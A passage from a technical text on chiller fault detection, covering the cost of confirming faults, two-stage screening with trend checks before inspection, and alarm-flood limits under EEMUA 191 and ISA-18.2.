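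The new evidence costs more, and much more for some faults. To confirm a small refrigerant leak, a technician may have to switch off the chiller, remove the refrigerant and weigh it. Under the cost rule given earlier, such a check is worthwhile only when the probability of a fault is fairly high, and few uncertain negatives will meet that threshold on their score alone.

Cheap checks can close most of that gap. Suppose a detector flags 100 periods of operation, five of which contain a real fault. An engineer first checks the trends for each period, recognises 80 per cent of the faults and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the healthy periods. That leaves 13 or 14 periods to inspect, four of them with real faults, so the chance that an inspection finds a fault rises from 5 to about 30 per cent. If checking the trends costs 5 per period and an inspection costs 500, the two stages miss one of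 the five faults but cost about 7,250 in total, compared with 50,000 for inspecting every period.

The number of flags can be a bigger obstacle than the cost of each. Under EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, or roughly 144 a day, is acceptable in steady running. More than about ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, in which an operator can no longer deal with each alarm properly. With 5 per cent of its readings flagged, a healthy chiller like the one in the experiments would produce 432 flags a day, three times the acceptable rate from one machine. Ten such chillers would produce 30 every ten minutes, day and night.

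Like false alarms, these flags would often come in long runs. If each run lasts an hour, the 432 flags amount to 1.2 events a day, which an engineer can easily investigate. Both documents reserve alarms for conditions that need a prompt response, and an uncertain negative seldom needs a response within minutes. It therefore belongs on a daily maintenance list, where it won't distract the operator from real alarms.

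In some plants, the only way to check a machine is to stop it, so an operator will probably wait for more data before acting on an uncertain negative. Waiting is reasonable for slow condenser fouling, which leaves weeks to act. For a fault that can destroy a compressor within an hour, the operator needs a lower detection threshold or another sensor, because human review would come too late.
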